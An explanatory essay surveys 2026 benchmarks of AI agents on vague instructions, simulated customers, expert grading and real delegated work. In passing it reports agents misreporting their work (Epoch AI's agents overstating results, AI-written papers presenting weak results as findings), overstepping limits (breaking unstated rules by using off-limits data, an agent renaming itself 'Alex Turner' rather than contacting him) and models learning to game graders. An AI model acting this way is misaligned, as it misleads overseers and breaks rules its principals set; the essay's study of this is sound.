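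The models often answered too early, filled the gaps with guesses and then relied on their own wrong answers. Splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem in both models that Laban and colleagues tested for this. Repeating all the facts at the end raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77%, but the model scored 91% when it got them in one message with no earlier conversation. Warning a model to expect incomplete instructions improved scores by only about 1%, according to the conference version of the paper (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026).

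*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers a different explanation: the models keep their ability but misread what the user means. Its remedy, a second model that rewrites the user's messages as one clear instruction, reduced the drop considerably. The two explanations are compatible, and the result is the same for a user. The difference matters more for forecasting, because the problem may disappear quickly if better software around the model can fix it.

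Newer models still have the problem, though it is smaller. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team tested GPT-5 and later models and found a drop of 33% instead of 39%, with some models losing only 10–20% on Python. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test in September with five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 percentage points, Grok 4.5 lost 16 and the much older GPT-4o lost 19. Laban's original scores imply a loss of 28 points for GPT-4o, so the set-up affects the result, and it is safer to compare models within one study.

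Li and colleagues also replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write its final answer again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, about a seventh of the drop. They rose by 22 points on tasks that involved calling software functions but fell by 13 points on programming tasks, presumably because the earlier replies contained useful code. A model's own earlier mistakes therefore explain only part of the drop.

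The gap may also be fairly easy to train away. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training five open models to match the answers they give when they have all the facts at once, which largely closed it. But the models were small, and the user was again simulated and always supplied every fact in the end.

Results from real follow-up questions are harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses questions that patients asked, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 points on the first question to 59.0 on the next. The later questions may simply have been harder, and the study didn't give the model the same questions in a single prompt for comparison.

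### Asking for what is missing

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask for missing information, as a competent employee would. Each of its 300 software and database tasks has three to five deliberate gaps, where facts are missing, ambiguous or contradictory. For example, one task requires a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent usually discovers a gap only after it has started work. It can then ask a language model, standing in for a human colleague, which returns the stored answer if the question addresses one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

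Agents can fail by asking too little or too much, so the researchers combine two quantities. Recall, R, is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve, and precision, P, is the share of its questions that are relevant. The score is

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that asks many unnecessary questions gets a low score. For example, an agent that resolves four out of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, which gives a score of 14.5%.

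Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. On the software tasks, its pass rate fell from 69% to 9%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 67% to 1%. Trinh and colleagues conclude that agents are held back by poor judgment about when to ask. That is probably right, but the pass rates make this judgment look worse than it is, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had a 61% chance of resolving each gap independently, it would resolve every gap in a task with four of them only 14% of the time.

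Agents have improved quickly here too. The top scores on Scale Labs' ranking are now 79.7 for Muse Wonder 1.0, 66.9 for MuseSpark 1.3 and 65.3 for GPT-6 Astra. In April, no model that had to ask for help reached 60% on either pass rate or Ask-F1. Trinh and colleagues had already found that a fairly small model learned to ask better questions when rewarded for doing so, and that the skill transferred between software and database work.

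What is missing matters as much as how much is missing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and each of the others left the goal, the context or the rules either ambiguous or unstated. Five models attempted them, each with four different harnesses (another name for scaffolds), for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the job and also kept to the rules of the complete version:

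| What the instructions leave unclear | Finished the job | Kept to the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal unstated | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context unstated | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules unstated | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

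The bottom row is the most worrying for anyone who delegates work. The agents finished as many jobs as they did with full instructions, but they broke a rule in every job they finished, for example by using data that was off limits. An ordinary test that only checked whether the job got done would have missed this. The standard is harsh, since nobody had told the agents about the rule, but a careful newcomer would sometimes stop and check.

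The results for unclear goals understate how well agents can do, because nobody answered the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues estimate that with answers, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was unstated. When the rules were unstated, it would have risen only from zero to 3.2%, mainly because agents rarely asked. How often they asked also varied with the harness, the software that runs the model. With a harness called NullClaw, agents asked for clarification in 27% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 9–11% for the other three. How often an agent asks therefore depends partly on software that a company can change without waiting for a better model.

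### A customer and a rulebook

*τ-bench* (2024) involves more interaction than asking a colleague one question at a time. It has agents do customer service, where they learn most of what they need to know through conversation. Another model plays the customer, following an instruction the agent can't see that describes who the customer is and what they want. The agent gets a policy document and tools for reading and changing the company's database. It might have to confirm the customer's identity, find the right order, check whether the policy allows a return and, if so, record the return.

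Each instruction is written to allow only one outcome under the policy, so a program can compare the final database with the correct one. The program also checks that the agent gave the customer any information they needed. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training agents with simulated users. The check can still miss a broken rule. For example, an agent that processes a return without first getting the customer's confirmation breaks the policy but leaves the database in the correct state.

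A company with thousands of customers also needs an agent that handles the same request properly every time. The benchmark measures this with pass^k, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all k attempts. If the agent's chance of success on task i is p_i, and its attempts are independent, then pass^k is the average of p_i^k over all tasks.

Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of success each time it attempts any task. Its pass^1 is 80%, its pass^4 is 41% (0.8⁴) and its pass^8 is 17%. A second agent always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so all three of its scores are 80%. A company could give the second agent the tasks it can do and leave the others to people, but the first agent could fail on any task. A different metric, pass@k, counts a task if any one of k attempts succeeds, so it favors the first agent, whose pass@8 is almost 100%.

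Real systems can rank differently on the two measures. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, agents using the Codex harness succeeded at least once in three attempts in 36% of cases, compared with 28% for NullClaw. But they succeeded all three times in 9.7% of cases, compared with 12.1% for NullClaw.

Later versions make the conversation harder. τ²-bench adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools, as in a technical support call where only the customer can press the buttons on their phone. *τ-Voice* makes the conversation live speech, and both sides can talk at once.

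Scores are hard to compare over time because the simulated customer keeps changing. Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, ranked Step-3.5-Flash first in April 2026, with 88.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% with GPT-5.2 playing the customer. The list combines results from different sources, so some of this gap may come from differences in set-up.

### Worlds that change during the task

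In τ-bench, the customer waits for the agent to reply, and in Vending-Bench, time advances only when the agent acts. *ARE* (2025), the first paper on Meta's Gaia2 benchmark, criticizes this feature because real events can happen while an agent is working, as they do in Gaia2. For example, an agent arranging a dinner might choose a restaurant and then get a message that a guest has cancelled.

The benchmark has 1,120 scenarios set among everyday apps such as email and shopping. Many involve time, so the agent may have to act at a certain moment or when something happens. In some scenarios, other AI agents replace the apps, and the agent has to work with them to complete its task. A later paper, *Gaia2* (2026), explains that a program checks every action that changes something, not only the final state. This would catch an agent that sent an embarrassing email and then deleted it. The paper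 reports trade-offs between reasoning, efficiency and robustness, as you would expect when time passes while a model thinks.

*TheAgentCompany* (2024) comes closest to office work. It simulates a small software firm, with 175 tasks in areas such as programming, project management and financial analysis. The agent uses the firm's chat system, file storage and code repository, which already contain data, but only its colleagues know some of what it needs. Language models play these colleagues, according to *TheMCPCompany* (2025). The agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" instead of contacting him was working in a simulated company like this one.

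Each task in TheAgentCompany has several checkpoints, so an agent gets partial credit for partial work. *LHAW* (2026) used this partial credit to choose tasks from which to remove information. The tasks had to be ones that agents could do with full instructions, but complete successes were too rare in the part of the benchmark it used. It therefore accepted tasks on which GPT-5.2 and two other models passed at least half of the checkpoints on average, and only 13 qualified. This is a weak result for models from around the start of 2026, but it covers only one part of the benchmark and is little evidence of what agents could do in late 2026.

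### How well does a model play a customer?

Nearly all of these tests share a weakness, because another language model plays the person. Hiring people for every run would be slow and expensive, and they would not behave the same way each time. The question is how much using a model instead changes the results.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time. The researchers then had 31 models play the customers. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, up to 77.8% of the time.

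Simulated customers seem to make the agent's job easier by being polite and well organised. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29%. People also complained more. A person may open by saying that they need help with a return, while a model gives its name, email address, order number and date. When the customer volunteers everything, the task becomes a much weaker test of how the agent handles vague requests. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that simulated customers gave details before the agent asked for them, which removed the step the task was supposed to test but barely affected the agent's score.

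*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on the retail tasks ranged from 67% to 76%, a difference that could easily be mistaken for progress between two generations of agents. The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks, spread evenly from ones the agent had always failed with a simulated customer to ones it had always passed.

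The average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50% by design. With Americans it was 45.2%, which is close, but the differences were larger on some groups of tasks and went in both directions. The agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39% of the time on tasks it had passed in 60% of simulated runs. Some of the first difference was bound to appear, because five failures in a row may partly reflect bad luck, but luck is a less convincing explanation for the second.

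The agent also succeeded less often for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4% of tasks) than for speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 33.4% and 52.1%, although only 22 participants in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. A benchmark with a single simulated customer would not reveal these gaps.

Making the simulated customers more realistic is difficult. Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions for GPT-5-mini based on what they had learned about real customers. Some of its behavior became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people did no better than the general ones. The agent failed more often with them, but probably because they were bad at following the instructions for their role.

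If easy simulated customers raised agents' scores by a constant amount, this would distort the trend line little, as would a constant error in METR's human times. The advantage is less likely to stay constant if companies train agents on conversations with simulated customers, as some researchers now do. Those agents could become very good at serving customers simulated by language models without improving as much with people. Zhou and colleagues sensibly suggest using simulations for broad comparisons, then checking with real people on a smaller set of tasks that the agents still rank in the same order.

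### Errors in the marking

Real customers also disagree with the automatic marking. Zhou and colleagues asked them after each conversation whether the agent had done the job. Customers thought the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes.

Customers can misjudge whether an agent succeeded because they can't see the database. They may believe that it has issued a refund when it hasn't. The scoring program can also be wrong, because it accepts only one final state even if the agent found another good solution. It also gives full marks for correctly refusing a request that the policy forbids, which a customer may well call a failure. Zhou and colleagues add that later audits found faults in the tasks and scoring of this version of τ-bench. They say these faults may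 affect the exact percentages but not the comparison between people and simulations, since both were given the same tasks.

Contamination is a separate problem. *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard run at Princeton, removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the examples that came with the agent included test questions.

Using a model as the judge introduces errors. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which measures how well agents handle follow-up requests, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 74.7% on the first request to 68.6% on the third. But the judge wasn't given what the agent's tools had returned earlier in the conversation, so a correct answer that reused this information could look unsupported. Nobody has worked out how much of the decline comes from that.

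### The parts of chaos that remain untested

These benchmarks cover several of the difficulties that make a task chaotic, including incomplete goals, hidden information, changing surroundings and other people. But they usually test only one or two at a time, and only in short tasks. Huang and colleagues, for example, stop each run after five minutes.

These tests also leave out real disagreement. In the marketing campaign, the sales director wants bold claims about prices, the legal team wants none, and somebody has to find a version that both will accept. Trinh and colleagues' tasks contain contradictions, but their quality rules require each one to have a single correct resolution, which the stand-in colleague supplies on request. Each τ-bench task has one customer and one correct outcome. A single correct outcome makes the marking reliable, but it excludes cases where the people in charge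 want different things and no stored answer exists.

Goals in these tests rarely change either. Laban's simulated user adds facts but doesn't take any back, and Laban suspects that people who change their minds would make the drop even steeper. In Gaia2 the surroundings change during a scenario. But a sales director might lose interest in a campaign over three weeks without sending a message to say so. An agent would have to notice that her replies were getting shorter, remember what she had liked at the start, and ask her before spending the rest of the budget.

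## How is work tested when only an expert can judge it?

When a sales director and a legal team disagree about a campaign, someone who knows the field has to judge whether the work is good enough. Tasks like this are judgment tasks, meaning no program can mark the result.

Automatic marking leaves out work that only an expert can judge, and it can also distort what models learn from reinforcement learning. If the program that gives the rewards only runs tests, a model gets the same reward for messy code as for clean code, provided both pass, so training improves what the tests check and may not improve the rest. The research group Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in AI capabilities around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, but it warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

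### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Software is a good place to look for this distortion because a program and a person can both judge the same code. AI Beat (2026) lists several reasons why code that passes its tests may still be unwelcome. It may be brittle, change files it shouldn't touch, or come with new tests that would miss later faults.

METR first compared test results with human review in 2025, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Its researchers reviewed four solutions that had passed the tests and judged none of them ready to use. Four solutions is a tiny sample, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects.

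In March 2026, METR published a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI solutions to 95 problems. The solutions came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written the code. They decided whether they would merge it, meaning add it to the project's main code, or request changes.

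The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this inconsistency, METR divided the maintainers' acceptance rate for each model by 68%, so a rate of 34% would be reported as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The average test score was 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rate and 35 points higher than the raw one.

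Some of the rejected solutions had only style problems, such as wordy code that ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke something else in the project or didn't fix the original problem. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject good AI code as good human code, which is hard to verify. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't take the result as a limit on what agents can do, and suspects that better prompting would fix many of the problems.

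The gap between test scores and acceptance rates would matter more for forecasts if it were growing. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best when released, the difference in growth was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with a gap that is growing, shrinking or staying the same.

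FrontierCode, a newer benchmark that the AI company Cognition published in June 2026, is designed to use maintainers' judgment without hiring them for every run. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each writing its tasks. Each task has a rubric, a list of marking criteria, written by a maintainer of the relevant project. According to AI Beat, the criteria include correct behaviour and not breaking existing features. The work still took at least 800 hours in total, and a rubric can only penalise faults that its writer thought of in advance.

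### METR's judgment tasks

Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update included judgment tasks that matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers are unusually well qualified to judge this work because it is close to what they do every day.

Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article reports that METR employees didn't consider any AI-designed evaluation useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These results are compatible if the bar is a minimum standard of competence, just as a job applicant's test exercise can be good enough without containing anything the employer would use. On that reading, models have improved at designing evaluations but haven't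 yet produced one that METR's employees consider useful.

Newsroom America doesn't define the standard for judging the designs, and it reports no human comparison for this task. If METR staff also found most designs by outside researchers useless, the models' failure would be less striking.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably come from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which METR had already used in its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) introduces LMCA, which contains short texts that defend a position, 951 critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of the critiques. The topics include decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and AI safety.

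The experts gave each critique an overall rating and six specific ones. Centrality is how important the attacked point is to the position, and strength is how successfully the critique attacks it. The other four are correctness, clarity, "dead weight" (how much of the text is beside the point) and whether the critique keeps to a single issue.

To score a model, researchers have it rate the same critiques and measure how far its ratings are from a human expert's. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the formula for ratings between 0 and 1:

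loss = 0.5|Δoverall| + 0.2|Δ(centrality × strength)| + 0.1|Δclarity| + 0.1|Δcorrectness| + 0.05|Δdead weight| + 0.05|Δsingle issue|

Here Δ is the difference between the model's value and the expert's, and a lower loss is better. The loss multiplies centrality by strength because even a strong attack on a side issue does little damage. If the expert rates clarity below 0.5, only the overall rating and clarity count, each with half the weight, presumably because nobody can judge the strength of an argument they can't follow.

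Suppose an expert gives a critique 0.5 overall, 0.8 for centrality and 0.5 for strength. A model gives it 0.7 overall and 0.9 for strength, and its other scores match the expert's. The difference in overall scores adds 0.10 to the loss. The product of centrality and strength is 0.72 instead of 0.40, which adds 0.064, for a total of 0.164.

A second scoring method compares how the model and the expert rank critiques of the same position. This is fairer to a model that orders the critiques correctly but rates them all slightly too high.

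The obvious human baseline is how closely a second expert agrees with the first. If METR's comparison works this way, "worse than people" means that models agree with the reference expert less than other people do. This is a reasonable but imperfect test of judgment, because careful experts in ethics can disagree about how strong an argument is. A model with unusual philosophical views could therefore get as high a loss as one with poor judgment. The test's set-up can also affect the results. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, most answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B reached the length limit before the reasoning was finished, so the researchers had to quadruple the limit and test the model on a smaller set.

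METR has found a similar pattern in its other work. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes agents that complete software projects requiring days or weeks of expert time when progress is easy to verify, but do much worse when they need strategic judgment or have to anticipate an adversary. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. But on a separate open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

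METR's verdict on evaluation design changed from "clearly below" to "borderline above", which suggests that AI's judgment is still improving. But these verdicts have no unit, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Two tests of open-ended research

Research takes a lot of judgment because the researcher has to choose what to try, decide what would count as evidence and notice when an approach has failed. In 2026, two groups tested agents' research judgment by giving them a problem that people had recently solved but whose solution the agents hadn't seen.

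In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI had models try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results can't be compared directly.

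Epoch AI's test needs less expert judgment than it may seem to, because a program can measure the gain. The test is open-ended because nobody tells the agent which method to try. The agents' reports overstated the results, so an expert who had read only the reports would have rated the work too highly.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) relied entirely on expert judgment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They worked with the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing credits and full internet access. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, and the original researchers then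 reviewed it as they would any other submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

The authors clearly rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The two agents did all the engineering without help, understood the questions, and proposed directions much like the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small data sets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

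The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human authors later raised. Over dozens of rounds, the AI reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text instead of redesigning the research, so a better reviewer alone might not have helped them much.

Two rejections are weak evidence about a success rate, since an agent with a 50% chance of acceptance would be rejected twice in a row a quarter of the time. The reviews and logs are more informative because they show that both projects fell well short of acceptance, for similar reasons. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, nearly all the same problems appeared.

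The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. But they had spent months on the same questions, so they were less likely than an ordinary reviewer to be fooled by a plausible but shallow paper. Kirgis and colleagues avoided ordinary peer review partly because a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the one that is accepted.

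None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026. METR (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but in September METR still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit that summary before METR approved the final text.

### Two tests of paid work

Outside research, the two best-known tests that rely on expert judgment appeared a few weeks apart in autumn 2025 and gave very different impressions. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) suggested that the best AI was close to matching professionals, but in the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the best agent failed at almost every task.

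GDPval covers 44 occupations, from nursing to financial analysis. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, each with a detailed brief and any files it needed. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called it a tie. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video, game development and product design. Using the freelancer's finished work as a reference, evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

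| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average human time | about 7 hours | about 29 hours |
| What a success means | As good as or better than a professional's work | A client would accept it |
| Best result at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

The gap between scores on the two tests then widened. OpenAI reported 70.9% on GDPval for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 the following March. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 3.75%. These models are now old, so their scores are more useful for understanding the two tests than for judging AI in late 2026.

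The freelance projects took four times as long on average, but length can explain only part of the gap. As a rough check, if Ord's constant failure rate holds, an agent that succeeds on 47.6% of seven-hour tasks should succeed on about 5% of 29-hour tasks, which is close to the real result. But the 29-hour average is misleading, because a few very long projects raise it. Half of the projects took 11.5 hours or less, and the same calculation gives a success rate of at least 30% on those. The overall score would then be 15% or more.

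The type of work probably explains more. Most GDPval tasks produce documents, spreadsheets or slides, which language models can write and check as text or code. A freelance project may require an animated video or a consistent set of architectural drawings, and the agents of 2025 were bad at looking at what they had made. Many of their results were incomplete, and some of the files wouldn't open.

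The graders also used different standards. GDPval's graders compared the AI's work with a professional's, so an AI can win with work that still needs correcting if the professional's is worse, and a tie counts as a success. Graders of the freelance projects judged whether a client would accept the work, and a client has no reason to accept an unusable video just because another supplier's was worse. Those projects also leave less room for partial success, since one missing file can spoil an otherwise fine delivery.

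GDPval's detailed briefs also help the models. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the instructions to less than half their length and left out context, which agrees with the tests of vague instructions in the previous section. The Remote Labor Index is messier in some respects, but it leaves out projects that require talking to the client. In both tests the agent submits its work once and gets no feedback, so neither measures how it would handle three weeks with a sales director who keeps changing her mind.

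A much newer test used a stricter standard, the one Epoch AI expects its employees to meet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met that standard, not even the two in the title, which top Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. These were among the strongest public models at the end of 2026, so the gap between benchmark scores and acceptable work hasn't closed. However, one research group's expectations are a narrow basis for conclusions about the economy.

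### How reliable are the graders?

All of these results depend on people who often disagree. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written code that their own projects had once merged. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the committees disagreed on whether to accept about one paper in four, and that new reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

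In GDPval, two experts agreed 71% of the time. To see what this does to a score, suppose each expert independently picks the wrong piece of work with probability e. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 71% between experts implies that each one picks the worse piece of work about 18% of the time. A model whose work was always better would then win only about 82% of comparisons, and GPT-5.4 had already passed that level. The real limit must be somewhat higher, because the calculation ignores ties and experts probably agree more often when one piece of work is much better. Still, small differences between models near the top of GDPval probably mean little.

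The evaluators of the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time. The actual evaluators were surely not choosing at random, since some failures are obvious, such as a file that won't open. But the 94.4% figure can't show whether they would agree about the rare projects that are nearly good enough, and those projects will determine the score as agents improve.

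The small sample adds more uncertainty. A score of 2.5% on 240 projects is six successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 5%. The rise to 3.75% is three more projects, so it could easily be luck.

More graders and more tasks would reduce this kind of random error, but expert time is expensive. Kirgis and colleagues needed days of review from people who knew the exact question, so they could study only two papers. Adding graders also doesn't remove a bias they all share, such as a dislike of work they know is from an AI. Blind comparison can reduce that bias, though it works less well if graders can recognise a model's style.

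Having a model do the grading is cheaper. OpenAI built an automatic grader for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. That may be good enough for comparing two models on ordinary office documents, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader's errors are random or favour, say, long and confident answers. METR found that models are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a more direct reason for caution because scoring arguments is a form of grading.

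Experts can correct an AI grader's score by rechecking a random sample of its results. Suppose the grader accepts 60% of 1,000 results, and experts recheck 100 of them. They reject 12 that the grader accepted and accept four that it rejected. The grader's score was eight percentage points too high, so the corrected score is 52%, give or take about eight points. The experts' 100 ratings alone would have given a margin of about ten points, so the grader adds little precision. It would save much more expert time if it made fewer mistakes.

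The correction also has to be repeated for each new generation of models. Once a grader is cheap enough to mark a million results, a company can use it to train models as well as to test them. The models may then learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly, including work it scores highly by mistake, and a correction measured on last year's models would no longer apply. Experts' standards can change too. METR notes that open-source maintainers may come to expect different things as agents write more of the code. To measure progress across years, graders would have to judge old and new work together without knowing which is which.

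## What do records of real delegated work show?

Experts also judge AI work as part of their ordinary jobs. A researcher who asks an agent to repair a training script soon learns whether the repair works, and the software logs her request, the agent's actions and any corrections she makes. Nobody has to invent the task or pay a grader, and the request stays as she wrote it.

OpenAI published two analyses of its own logs in 2026, both titled *Research acceleration*. The first, subtitled "The view inside OpenAI", appeared on 6 September, and the second, subtitled "The jagged frontier", appeared on 18 November. OpenAI uses "researcher" to mean anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

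### How OpenAI counts a success

For the September analysis, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of tasks that researchers had given to coding agents. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. Its graphs leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and the main one also leaves out points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could distort the success rate a lot. Suppose the classifier can't determine the outcome of 40 out of 100 tasks and labels 46% of the other 60 as successes. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 28% to 68%. Judgment tasks are probably underrepresented among those 60, because a proposal for an experiment may never get a clear verdict the way a repaired script does when it runs or crashes.

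Agents also needed a lot of help. Over the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can meet that description and still need frequent correction. OpenAI also set the goal itself and used its own measurements to judge that it had been met.

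### Twice the success rate in seven months

The main November figures count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so these percentages can't simply be added to the end of the September graph.

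Success also depended on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when they wrote inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users.

With a difference that large, a change in the mix of tasks could raise the overall success rate even if agents didn't improve at all. If 10% of tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code, the overall rate would be about 30%, and it would rise to 47% if monitoring grew to 40% of tasks. Such a shift may have happened, because the September report lists monitoring among the kinds of work that researchers delegated much more often in August than in January. Researchers also learn which requests agents can't handle and stop making them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that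 stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the trend.

Better choices of task probably don't explain the whole rise from 23% to 46%. Agents also improved quickly during 2026 on tests where nobody could choose easier tasks for them, such as METR's. But the logs alone can't show how much of the rise came from better agents.

### How harder tasks can hide progress

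The mix can also change in the other direction, since people tend to give harder work to an assistant that has done well. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks in March and another 100 in October, all of which would take a person about three hours:

| | Routine tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 40 of 80 succeed (50%) | 2 of 20 succeed (10%) | 42% |
| October | 21 of 30 succeed (70%) | 21 of 70 succeed (30%) | 42% |

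The agents' success rate has risen by 20 percentage points on both kinds of task, but their overall success rate hasn't changed. The overall rate would have risen to 62% if researchers had kept the same mix of tasks as in March.

Grouping tasks by human time, as OpenAI does, solves only part of this problem. It avoids comparing a three-hour task with a seven-hour one, but two three-hour tasks can still differ greatly in how messy they are or how much private knowledge they need.

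There is good evidence that people have been delegating longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with an automated system that protects users' privacy. Between the start and middle of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task estimated at more than eight human hours rose nearly tenfold. Heavier use may explain some of that increase, because someone who makes more requests is more likely to include a long one, but the increase is probably too large for that to explain all of it. If tasks did become longer, they probably also became harder in other ways.

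### Naam's 33-fold gap

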